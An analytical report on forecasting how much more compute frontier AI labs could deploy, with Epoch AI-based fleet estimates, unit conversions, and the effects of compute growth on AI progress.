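# Forecasting how much more compute frontier AI labs could deploy, and how much they would if they expected powerful AI soon

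## What is being forecast, and why

Compute is the computing power that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on. It comes from specialised chips, and a large data centre can hold hundreds of thousands of them. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They have been increasing their compute severalfold each year, but they still use only part of what they could obtain. Other firms use much of the world's supply, and each project within a lab gets only a fraction of the lab's chips. A lab with a strong enough reason could put far more compute into a single purpose than it does today.

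Forecasting how much more compute frontier AI labs might deploy requires two estimates. The first is how much compute a lab could devote to a given use by a given date. The second is how much it would choose to pay for if its leaders and funders expected powerful AI soon. Powerful AI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at expert level or better.

### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Researchers give the size of a training run in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. A lab's fleet is all the chips, owned or rented, that it can run at a given time. Fleets are usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after an Nvidia chip. This report uses the definition in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset on the largest labs, which divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's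 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, though real workloads run well below a chip's peak.

Labs often disclose electrical power instead of chip counts. A figure in gigawatts usually means the peak draw of the computing equipment alone, without cooling. Newer chips provide more compute per gigawatt. The specifications in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) imply about 690,000 H100e for a gigawatt of H100s and about 1.2 million for a gigawatt of the newer GB200s. A lab that replaces old chips with new ones therefore gains compute without needing more power.

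Budgets are set in dollars a year, so a forecaster needs a rental price to convert them into chips. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before. It estimates that Anthropic paid $1.95 per H100e-hour in 2024. At that price, one H100e costs about $17,000 a year, and a billion dollars a year rents about 58,000 of them. The conversion changes with rental prices, which rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

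For a single training run, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this conversion:

$$\text{cost}=\frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second}\times\text{utilisation}\times 3600}\times\text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the main phase of training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. With those ranges, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on chips with the H100's 16-bit speed costs between $1.2 billion and $5.6 billion. The 16-bit peak is half the 8-bit peak that defines the H100e, so a forecaster who confuses the two will be wrong by a factor of two.

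### What a lab does with its compute

A lab uses its chips for experiments, training runs and inference. Experiments test ideas, generate artificial training data and produce models that nobody outside the lab sees. Training runs, including the lab's largest, produce the models it releases. Inference means running finished models, mainly to serve customers. R&D compute is the compute used for experiments and training runs.

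Final training runs account for less of a lab's compute than people tend to assume when they think of it all as "training". OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that only about a tenth of that went to the final runs behind released models. They found 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The final runs' share of the FLOP actually performed is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a big run does.

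All these uses draw on the same chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of AI development in which the shares of compute for customers, capability research and safety research must add up to one. In practice, some chips are harder to move between uses than others. When a cloud company runs a lab's model for its own customers, the lab may earn money from that compute but, as Epoch AI points out, have no power to move it to research.

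### Headroom and conditional deployment

Headroom is the compute a lab could put to a stated use by a stated date, divided by what it puts to that use now:

$$H(u,T)=\frac{C_{\max}(u,T)}{C_{\text{now}}(u)}$$

Here *u* is the use and *T* the date, and the number is meaningless unless both are specified. For example, a lab might have a million H100e and use 100,000 of them for its largest run. If it stopped everything else and gave that run all its compute, its headroom for the run next month would be ten. Its headroom for the whole fleet next month would be close to one, because hardly any lab can add a data centre in a month. Headroom for the fleet in three years depends on contracts and construction, and could be large again.

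Epoch AI uses the word more loosely, for the part of the world's compute that frontier labs do not yet use. It estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could grow five- to sevenfold if they took over every other chip. Long-term contracts tie up much of that remaining compute, though, so the figure is an upper limit and does not indicate when the labs could reach it.

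Conditional deployment is the smaller of the compute a lab can obtain by a given date and the compute it would pay for if it held a stated belief.

$$D(u,T\mid p,\tau)=\min\{\,C_{\max}(u,T),\;W(u,T\mid p,\tau)\,\}$$

The belief has two parts, a probability *p* of powerful AI and a period *τ* within which it would arrive. *W* is the lab's willingness to spend, converted into compute at the prices it would face. Spending here includes more than cash, since a lab can also take chips from customers and lose revenue, or take them from experiments and slow its later research. It also matters whose belief *p* is, because investors who are not convinced will set the limit even if the lab's leaders are.

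Because the forecast is conditional on a lab expecting powerful AI soon, two forecasters who disagree by twenty years about when it will arrive can still agree on what the lab would do. Each can then weight that answer by their own probability that the condition holds.

### Why a trend line gives a different answer

Suppose the lab above has quadrupled both its fleet and its largest run every year. On that trend, in six months its largest run will use 200,000 H100e out of a fleet of two million. Suppose also that by then the lab could move half the fleet into one run, with the rest committed to contracts and essential work. The run could then use a million H100e, a headroom of ten over the lab's largest run today. How much of that it uses depends on what its leaders and funders believe. All the figures in this table are invented.

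| Probability of powerful AI within three years | Would pay for (H100e) | Could have (H100e) | Conditional deployment (H100e) | Multiple of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 1 |
| 30% | 600,000 | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 3 |
| 50% | 1,500,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 5 |

The trend matches the top row because the people who chose the size of past runs held roughly that belief. If one striking result persuades the board that the odds are 50%, the lab can change its choice within weeks, but the change will take a year or more of new data to appear in the trend line. The lab can also fall below its trend if funders lose faith. In the bottom row, supply is the limit, so stronger belief would not add compute, and a forecaster would do better to study contracts and power supplies than the board's beliefs.

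### Why forecasters want the numbers

One worry is that AI capabilities could jump suddenly. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) gave a probability of about 25% that AI would go from being able to automate a fifth of cognitive work to all of it in under a year, assuming it got there by 2100. Much of the speed in such cases would come from labs quickly devoting a bigger share of all existing chips to their training runs. According to Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, the public and governments would get less warning, and researchers would have less time to work on the safety of systems that resemble the dangerous ones without yet being dangerous. Fewer rivals would also keep up, which could concentrate power in one company or state.

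The opposite worry, or hope, is that labs will run out of room to grow. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow little faster than the chip industry does, and Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold chips was growing about 2.5 times a year. For the labs to keep quadrupling their compute each year, the world's capital spending on AI would have to more than double every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Without that speed-up, compute would still grow, because chips would keep improving and even a flat budget would add to the stock for years.

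Governments have their own reason to forecast compute. Gan models an agreement between two countries to pause frontier development, with one country six months behind the other. The model assumes that compute doubles every six months, even during the pause. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier. Two years later, it would need less than six months. The inputs are illustrative, but this time would shrink as long as compute kept growing, so anyone drafting such an agreement needs a forecast of how fast compute will grow.

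### What a slowdown in compute would do to progress

How much a lack of headroom matters depends on how closely AI progress follows compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives an answer for one measure of progress, the time horizon devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent is likely to succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

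Whitfill and colleagues start from two assumptions. The horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of algorithms *A*, so that *Y* = *F*(*AC*). And algorithms improve through experiments, which take experimental compute *E*:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

A positive *β* means that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. *A* can then grow at a steady rate only if *E* grows as well, and its growth rate settles at *λ/β* times that of *E*. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of R&D compute *R*, the growth rate *g* of the horizon is

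$$g_Y=\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_R$$

where *ε* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Both growth rates were roughly constant from 2019 to 2025, which implies that *ε* was constant too. If it stays constant, the two growth rates are proportional: halve the growth of R&D compute, and the horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

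To check that *ε* is constant, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. A single slope fitted the 30 data points well (an R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after correcting for how efficiently each model used its compute), with some flattening at the top. They do not consider the test decisive.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025 and which imply slower growth from about 2028. In this scenario, agents that succeed half the time at month-long tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the period of slower growth. If the flattening in the data is real, the delays are longer, and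 week-long tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two. They call the scenario mainly illustrative, and the projections behind it are now more than a year old.

The same work estimates *ε* at about 0.45, so a sudden tenfold increase in training compute, with algorithms unchanged, would lengthen the horizon roughly 2.8 times. That equals ten or eleven months of progress at the old pace, though some of the gain would later be lost if the chips were taken from experiments. Whether such a gain could produce the leap that Davidson described depends on how much more compute it takes to get from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work to AI that can do all of it.

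The most contestable assumption is that algorithms improve through compute alone. It rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve AI ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. But that calculation assumes OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year and leaves out AI workers, which now do a good deal of the research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI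 assistance with 80% of the speed-up.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that a lab has a strong reason to give its researchers more chips for experiments as they become more productive. Counting that growth brings AI's share below half. Tadepalli uses a model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45, so doubling either input alone speeds up research by roughly 40%. On both accounts, labour matters more than Whitfill and colleagues allowed, and a compute slowdown would probably cause a shorter delay than they forecast, though still a long one.

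The steady trend they relied on has also become less certain. METR (2026) re-estimated the series in January with a larger set of tasks and still found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that update, puts the pace for recent models much higher, at tenfold a year, but expects it to fall back once reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, takes up a sizeable part of compute spending. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability.

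Testing the forecast against new models will be difficult. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours, about a tenth of a working month, are unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

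## Measuring the compute each lab uses now

Headroom is a ratio, so counting only half of a lab's current chips doubles its apparent headroom. Labs almost never publish chip counts. OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed the size of its fleet over several years, and it gave the figures in gigawatts. For the others, Epoch AI combines outside estimates of power, reported cloud spending, evidence about particular data centres and parent companies' chip purchases. Its AI Chip Users explorer, launched in September 2026, covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI unit, formerly xAI). The newest estimates are for the end of 2025 and include every chip a lab had available, even if it was idle.

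### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI reported 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert these into H100e, a forecaster has to know which chips drew the power. OpenAI rents mostly on contracts of several years, so chips stay in its fleet once they arrive, and each year's additions should resemble what Nvidia was selling at the time. Epoch AI therefore divides each year's new megawatts among Nvidia's chips in proportion to the power that each type sold would draw. If Nvidia sold a million H100s drawing 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s drawing 1,000, then 60 of every 100 MW that OpenAI added went to H100s. The rest is arithmetic:

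$$\text{H100e added}=\sum_i \frac{P\,s_i}{w_i\,k}\,h_i$$

*P* is the power added, *s* the share that goes to chip type *i*, *w* the server power per chip, *k* an allowance for networking and other equipment, and *h* the chip's compute in H100e. An H100 uses 1,275 watts in its server and about 1,450 with the allowance. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, uses about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. Each new megawatt gave OpenAI roughly 700 H100e in 2024 and more than 1,000 in 2025, because Blackwell chips arrived in quantity that year. OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 H100e to 386,000 and then to 1.74 million, roughly quadrupling each year while its power tripled.

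None of the inputs is certain, and Epoch AI handles this with a Monte Carlo model. A computer draws a value at random for each input from a range the modellers think plausible, works out the answer, and repeats this many times. The median of all the answers becomes the central estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles become the ends of the 90% interval. These are the ranges for OpenAI at the end of 2025:

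| Input | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding error in the 1,900 MW figure | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| Correction in case the figure includes cooling | ×0.99 | ×0.73 to ×1.05 |
| Other error in OpenAI's figure | ×1.04 | ×0.90 to ×1.20 |
| Delay between Nvidia's sale and first use | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters |
| Allowance for networking and other equipment | ×1.14 | ×1.00 to ×1.35 |
| **Fleet** | **1.74 million H100e** | **1.25 to 2.19 million H100e** |

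For its cooling correction, Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant the power of its computing equipment alone, and a 10% chance that it meant the power of whole buildings, in which case the true figure is smaller by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. If OpenAI did mean whole buildings, the fleet could be as small as about a million H100e. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ranges, on which the interval depends, are partly guesswork.

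### From dollars to chips

A second way to estimate a lab's fleet is to divide its annual rate of spending on compute by the yearly rent of one H100e. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. A yearly total reflects the average fleet over the year, which for a company growing this fast is much smaller than the fleet in December. If spending rose steadily, it had reached a rate of about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's spending model estimates the fleet on that date at 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million, which would mean OpenAI was paying roughly $1.70 per H100e-hour. The power model's estimate is very close, at 1.74 million. The two models' estimates for the end of 2024, 506,000 and 384,000, are further apart, though their intervals overlap.

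The match between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not fully independent. Epoch AI says it interprets OpenAI's gigawatts as equipment power partly because that agrees better with the spending estimate.

Dollars have also become a worse guide since then, because labs now pay very different prices for similar chips. Long contracts in August 2025 cost about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google for $920 million a month. If those are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, Google is paying about $4.50 per H100e-hour. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investor newsletter on Anthropic's stock-market filing, reports that the company's costlier short-term compute came to $5.0 billion in one quarter. That would rent about 500,000 H100e for three months at Google's price, or about 1.5 million at $1.50 an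 hour.

### Anthropic and the evidence from data centres

Anthropic has published no power figures, so Epoch AI infers its compute at the end of 2024 from its spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was then spending on compute at an annual rate of $3.58 billion, which at $1.95 per H100e-hour gives 209,000 H100e.

OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI allows for 1.0 to 1.9 GW and assumes that about half the power went to Trainium2, a chip designed by Amazon. Trainium2 supplies about 750 H100e per megawatt, against about 980 for the mix of Nvidia and Google chips that makes up the rest. Epoch AI therefore estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% would lower the estimate by only 15%, so nearly all the uncertainty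 comes from the power figure.

Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller fleet. It reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's bill, while the memo puts its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. At OpenAI's prices, that spending would pay for only about 730,000 H100e, below the interval. Anthropic may have paid less per chip, since Trainium and Google's chips are cheap, or it may have added most of its capacity late in the year.

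Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier, the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, held 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, has about 200,000 H100e and probably also serves Anthropic. Together the two sites have 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, and Anthropic also rents Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere, so a total above one million is plausible.

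Extrapolating from one site is riskier. According to its *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI once estimated Amazon's total output of Trainium2 chips from Project Rainier at about 2.5 million. It lowered the estimate to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its own numbers.

Site evidence works best for SpaceXAI, which at the end of 2025 ran most of its work at two data centres in and around Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Colossus 1 had 230,000 Nvidia chips, according to company statements, and the first phase of Colossus 2 had another 110,000. Together these chips are equivalent to 554,000 H100e. Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's next phase was also running by December 31, and adds about 61,000 H100e for smaller sites and rented chips. The estimate is 635,000 H100e, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below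 it because the next phase could only add chips. Epoch AI gave a figure of 615,000 in its launch announcement.

### Chips inside Google and Meta

Google and Meta own more chips than any independent lab rents, but their AI labs get only part of them. To estimate how much compute these labs use, Epoch AI takes the chips the parent company has bought, subtracts those not yet running, and multiplies by the lab's share.

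Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, three-quarters of it in TPUs, its own chips. Some of that was still in transit, in storage or waiting for installation. The cloud company CoreWeave said in 2025 that installation took it about three months, and later that it had got this down to weeks. When a company's stock of chips is growing quickly, even a short delay takes a large bite out of the total. If the stock grows *G*-fold a year and every chip waits *L* years, the share in operation is

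$$G^{-L}$$

If a company's stock of chips triples each year and new chips take one quarter to start running, 76% of the stock is running at any given time. If they take two quarters, 58% is running. Epoch AI uses a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters, and its median estimate is that 69% of Google's stock is running, or 3.4 million H100e.

Assuming the same delay for all chips can also mislead. In an extreme case from Epoch AI, two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start running at once. If the stock triples annually, 56% of it is running, whereas a uniform one-year delay would imply 33%. Delays also vary between chip generations. In early 2025, overheating racks held up many GB200s for months after cloud companies had received them.

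The next step is to divide Google's working chips between DeepMind and everything else. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. Part of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, and part of the other half runs search, advertising and other products. DeepMind's share is therefore

$$0.5\times 0.35+0.5\times 0.57\approx 46\%$$

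where 35% is Epoch AI's median for DeepMind's part of the cloud half and 57% its median for DeepMind's part of the internal half. Both are educated guesses. The firm thinks that business use of Gemini took less than a million of the cloud half's roughly two million H100e, because Google trailed Anthropic and OpenAI in that market.

The best clue to the internal half is a line in the accounts of Google's parent, Alphabet. That line is mostly AI research and came to $16.8 billion in 2025. Google's own chips probably cost it less than $1 per H100e-hour, so if half of the $16.8 billion went on compute, DeepMind would have had about a million H100e for research alone. The research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training and research use about 40% of Google's compute. Adding Gemini's consumer use to that would leave very little for Google's other products. Epoch AI's final estimate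 for DeepMind is 1.58 million H100e, with an interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million.

At Meta, the competing use is recommender systems, the models that choose posts and advertisements. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capex that year would go to its core business, but this doesn't settle how its AI compute is split. If 70% of capex went to AI and 51% went to the core business, the core business would include the 30% not spent on AI. Recommenders would then get the other 21%, which is less than a third of the AI spending. Outside analysts guess that frontier AI and recommenders each get about half the chips. Epoch AI uses a range of 33% to 80% for the lab's share and adds a small amount of rented compute.

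| Lab | Main evidence | Fleet, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own power figures | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Google's chips and a guessed share | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | OpenAI's estimate of its power | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's chips and a guessed share | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
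| SpaceXAI | Known data centres | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

OpenAI's estimated lead over DeepMind is well within the margin of error. DeepMind could have had anywhere from a little over half to nearly one and a half times OpenAI's median estimate.

### Models on other companies' clouds

The table treats OpenAI and Anthropic differently. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, and OpenAI's gigawatt figure probably excludes those chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that counting them would add about 25% to OpenAI's fleet, with 50% as an upper bound. In later documentation, it uses 25% as the high estimate.

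But when Amazon, Google or Microsoft serve Anthropic's Claude models, Anthropic pays for the compute and books all the revenue, so its compute total already includes those chips. They are probably a small part of that total. Anthropic's partners reportedly received $360 million as their share of these sales in 2025. Epoch AI infers that total sales through the partners were about $1 billion, which would have needed roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute.

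By the table's figures, OpenAI had 46% more compute than Anthropic. The lead grows to about 60% if partners' clouds are excluded for both labs, and to about 80% if they are included for both. The narrower definition is the right one for estimating how large a training run a lab could start, because the lab may not control its partners' chips.

### More than 5 GW each by the end of 2026

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, gave more recent figures in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. He said OpenAI began 2026 with 2 GW and Anthropic with less, and that both would end the year above 5 GW. He counts Claude on Amazon's cloud as Anthropic's compute, as Epoch AI does. SemiAnalysis is one of Epoch AI's sources, so agreement between their figures is not a fully independent check. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about reporting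 by The Information, puts Anthropic at 1.4 GW in 2025 and 5 GW in 2026.

If OpenAI's new capacity in 2026 were as efficient as GB200s, 5 GW would provide about 5.5 million H100e, just over three times its fleet a year earlier. The same assumption gives about 5.5 million for Anthropic, but the figure would be 4.3 million at the average efficiency of its 2025 fleet. Epoch AI expected each lab's compute to grow nearly fourfold, which would require newer chips or closer to 6 GW.

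The conversion is also getting harder for OpenAI, because Nvidia's sales will be a less accurate guide to the chips OpenAI uses. Dina (2026) reports in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that the cloud company TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 MW of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics chips.

OpenAI's planned spending provides a rough check on the 5 GW figure. Patel estimates that compute costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, apparently per year. At that rate, the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend in 2026 would pay for an average of 3.3 to 5 GW over the year. A fleet growing steadily from 1.9 to 5 GW would average about 3.2 GW, which roughly matches the planned spending if OpenAI is paying at the top of Patel's range.

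Anthropic would have to grow faster to reach its 5 GW. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. At Patel's prices, that pays for an average of only 1.2 to 1.8 GW, so most of the year's new capacity would have to arrive after June.

### What H100e leaves out

Patel also said that the latest chips deliver three to five times as much performance per watt as the previous generation. Measured in H100e, a GB200 delivers only about 1.75 times as much per watt as an H100. The gap may be partly because he was comparing different chips, but H100e also counts only peak 8-bit arithmetic, and many AI workloads depend on other things.

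Memory is the main limit on how close chips get to their peak speed when running a language model. The model writes one token, or fragment of a word, at a time, and for each token the chips must read the parts of the model in use from memory. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* considers a model that fills 1.6 terabytes, running on 20 H100s. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds and the reading takes 27 milliseconds, so the chips run at about 0.2% of their peak. Operators can use more of the chips' capacity by serving many users at once, so that one reading of the model produces a token for each user, but bigger batches tend to make each user wait longer.

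Training uses very large batches, so arithmetic speed is more often the limit, and H100e is a fair measure for a large run. H100e is less reliable for inference and for the stages of reinforcement learning in which the model generates long answers.

H100e could overstate or understate a chip's capacity for those uses. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, a page from the venture capital firm Wing, calculates that low-precision arithmetic became at least 56 times faster from the A100 to Nvidia's Rubin chips, while memory speed rose only 11-fold. This suggests that a measure based on arithmetic would overstate the capacity of new chips.

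Networking, by contrast, can make H100e understate a chip's output. H100e counts each GB200 chip as 2.5 H100s. But Nvidia sells the GB200 in racks of 72 chips, with links fast enough to run a large model across the whole rack. A forum post on SemiWiki about SemiAnalysis's tests reports up to 100 times the output of an H100 system when users need quick responses. This is a best case, and the advantage shrinks again at the very fastest response speeds.

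In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that by this measure the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. After one year, a forecaster who used H100e to estimate how many agents the newer stock could run would be too low by a factor of nearly 1.8, which is about the ratio between the top and bottom of the 90% interval for OpenAI's fleet.

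H100e works least well as a unit for chips built only for inference. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* say that OpenAI and other labs are evaluating systems from Cerebras and Nvidia's Groq line, which favor fast responses over total output, for uses such as live voice conversation. A lab that bought many of these systems could serve such users much better while adding little H100e to its fleet, and it might be unable to use the new chips for its next large training run.

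## How much a lab could free by reallocating its own compute

A lab that wants much more compute for one purpose next month has to take it from other uses, because new data centres usually take a year or more to build and rented chips can take months to arrive. How much it could gain depends on how it divides its compute now.

### How labs divide their fleets

The most recent breakdown comes from Dylan Patel, who said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that labs had so far put about 50% of their compute into research, 10% into developing the final model and 40% into inference. These are round numbers, given in conversation. Research means testing ideas, such as new architectures, mixes of training data and training settings, while development means training the model that the lab will release.

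Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) puts compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion for the same quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. Patel estimates that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year from each megawatt of inference. At that rate, it needed about 1.4 GW to serve its customers. Patel puts the usual price of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year, so $40 billion a year would pay for 2.7 to 4 GW, and inference would take between a third and a half of that. Both rates are Patel's, so this shows only that his figures are consistent with the accounts. Anthropic also paid far more than the usual price for some short-term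 compute, which would make its total compute smaller and the share used for inference larger.

The best-documented split of compute spending is OpenAI's for 2024, which Epoch AI worked out from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown to investors. The reported figures are $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure is "amortised", meaning that its cost is spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and therefore counted $2 billion for 2024, which brings R&D compute to $5 billion of a $6.8 billion total, or 74%. The share would be 69% if only the $1 billion were counted and 80% if the cost were spread over four years, so the assumption matters little. The documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. They probably also omit what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in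 its own products.

Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the final training run for each released model. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it drew partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. All the final runs together cost about $500 million, or 7% of OpenAI's compute spending for the year.

Downing reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing also indicates that most of the company's compute goes to R&D, which is consistent with Patel's 60%.

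### Little room for R&D, more for the largest run

Suppose R&D takes a share *r* of the fleet, and the lab moves a fraction *k* of everything else into it. The headroom for R&D is then

$$H_{\text{R\&D}}=1+\frac{k(1-r)}{r}$$

If 60% of a lab's compute goes to R&D, which is Patel's figure, the lab would have about 1.7 times as much R&D compute if it stopped serving customers entirely, and 1.3 times as much if it moved only half of its inference chips. About a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025 was probably in its partners' clouds, and if Anthropic could not move that tenth, it could increase its R&D compute to at most 1.5 times its current level. For OpenAI, the 2024 split between R&D and inference gives a maximum of only 1.4 times. Any lab that already uses more than half its compute for R&D cannot double its R&D compute by reallocating.

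A single training run uses a much smaller share of a lab's compute. Patel says that pretraining Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, used less than 200 MW for about two months. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Anthropic's whole fleet had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025 according to OpenAI's memo, and somewhat under 2 GW according to Patel. Dividing these figures by 200 MW gives a headroom of seven to ten times. Even without taking any chips from customers, Anthropic could have made the run four to six times as large by using the 60% of its compute in R&D.

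These ratios apply to the start of 2026. Anthropic was on course for more than 5 GW by the end of the year, and dividing that by the Mythos run's 200 MW would give a headroom above 25. But the largest run has probably grown too, so the larger fleet should be compared with a newer run. The 200 MW also measures the most chips in use at one time. Reinforcement learning, which came after pretraining, used fewer chips at any one site, though the podcast's host thought it had probably used more compute in total.

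### What stops a lab from using all of it

No lab has its whole fleet at one site. Anthropic's largest site at the end of 2025, Project Rainier, had about 470,000 of the company's 1.19 million H100e. Those chips draw a little over 600 MW, so a run confined to the site could have been about three times the size of the Mythos run. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, assumed that OpenAI had one cluster of about 100,000 H100s in 2024, in a fleet that reached 460,000 by the end of the year. Dean thought a larger run was unlikely because at least three companies supplied the chips and the links between their data centres were probably too weak.

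This is a hard limit for a run at one site until someone builds a bigger one. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. OpenAI's fleet has grown faster than that, so the share of a fleet that one site can hold is probably not rising. SpaceXAI is an exception because nearly all its chips were in or near Memphis at the end of 2025.

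A lab can get around the limit by training across several sites, but this slows training and takes more engineering. In pretraining, each chip works on part of a batch of text, and the chips then combine their results before starting the next batch. Combining results takes very little time inside a data centre. Links between distant data centres are slower, so the chips spend more time waiting unless engineers find ways to combine results less often. Labs also own or rent several kinds of chip, and code written for one kind needs reworking for another. Patel cites the difficulty of coordinating clusters and of training across sites as reasons why a lab with 2 GW might manage to use only 200 MW for a run.

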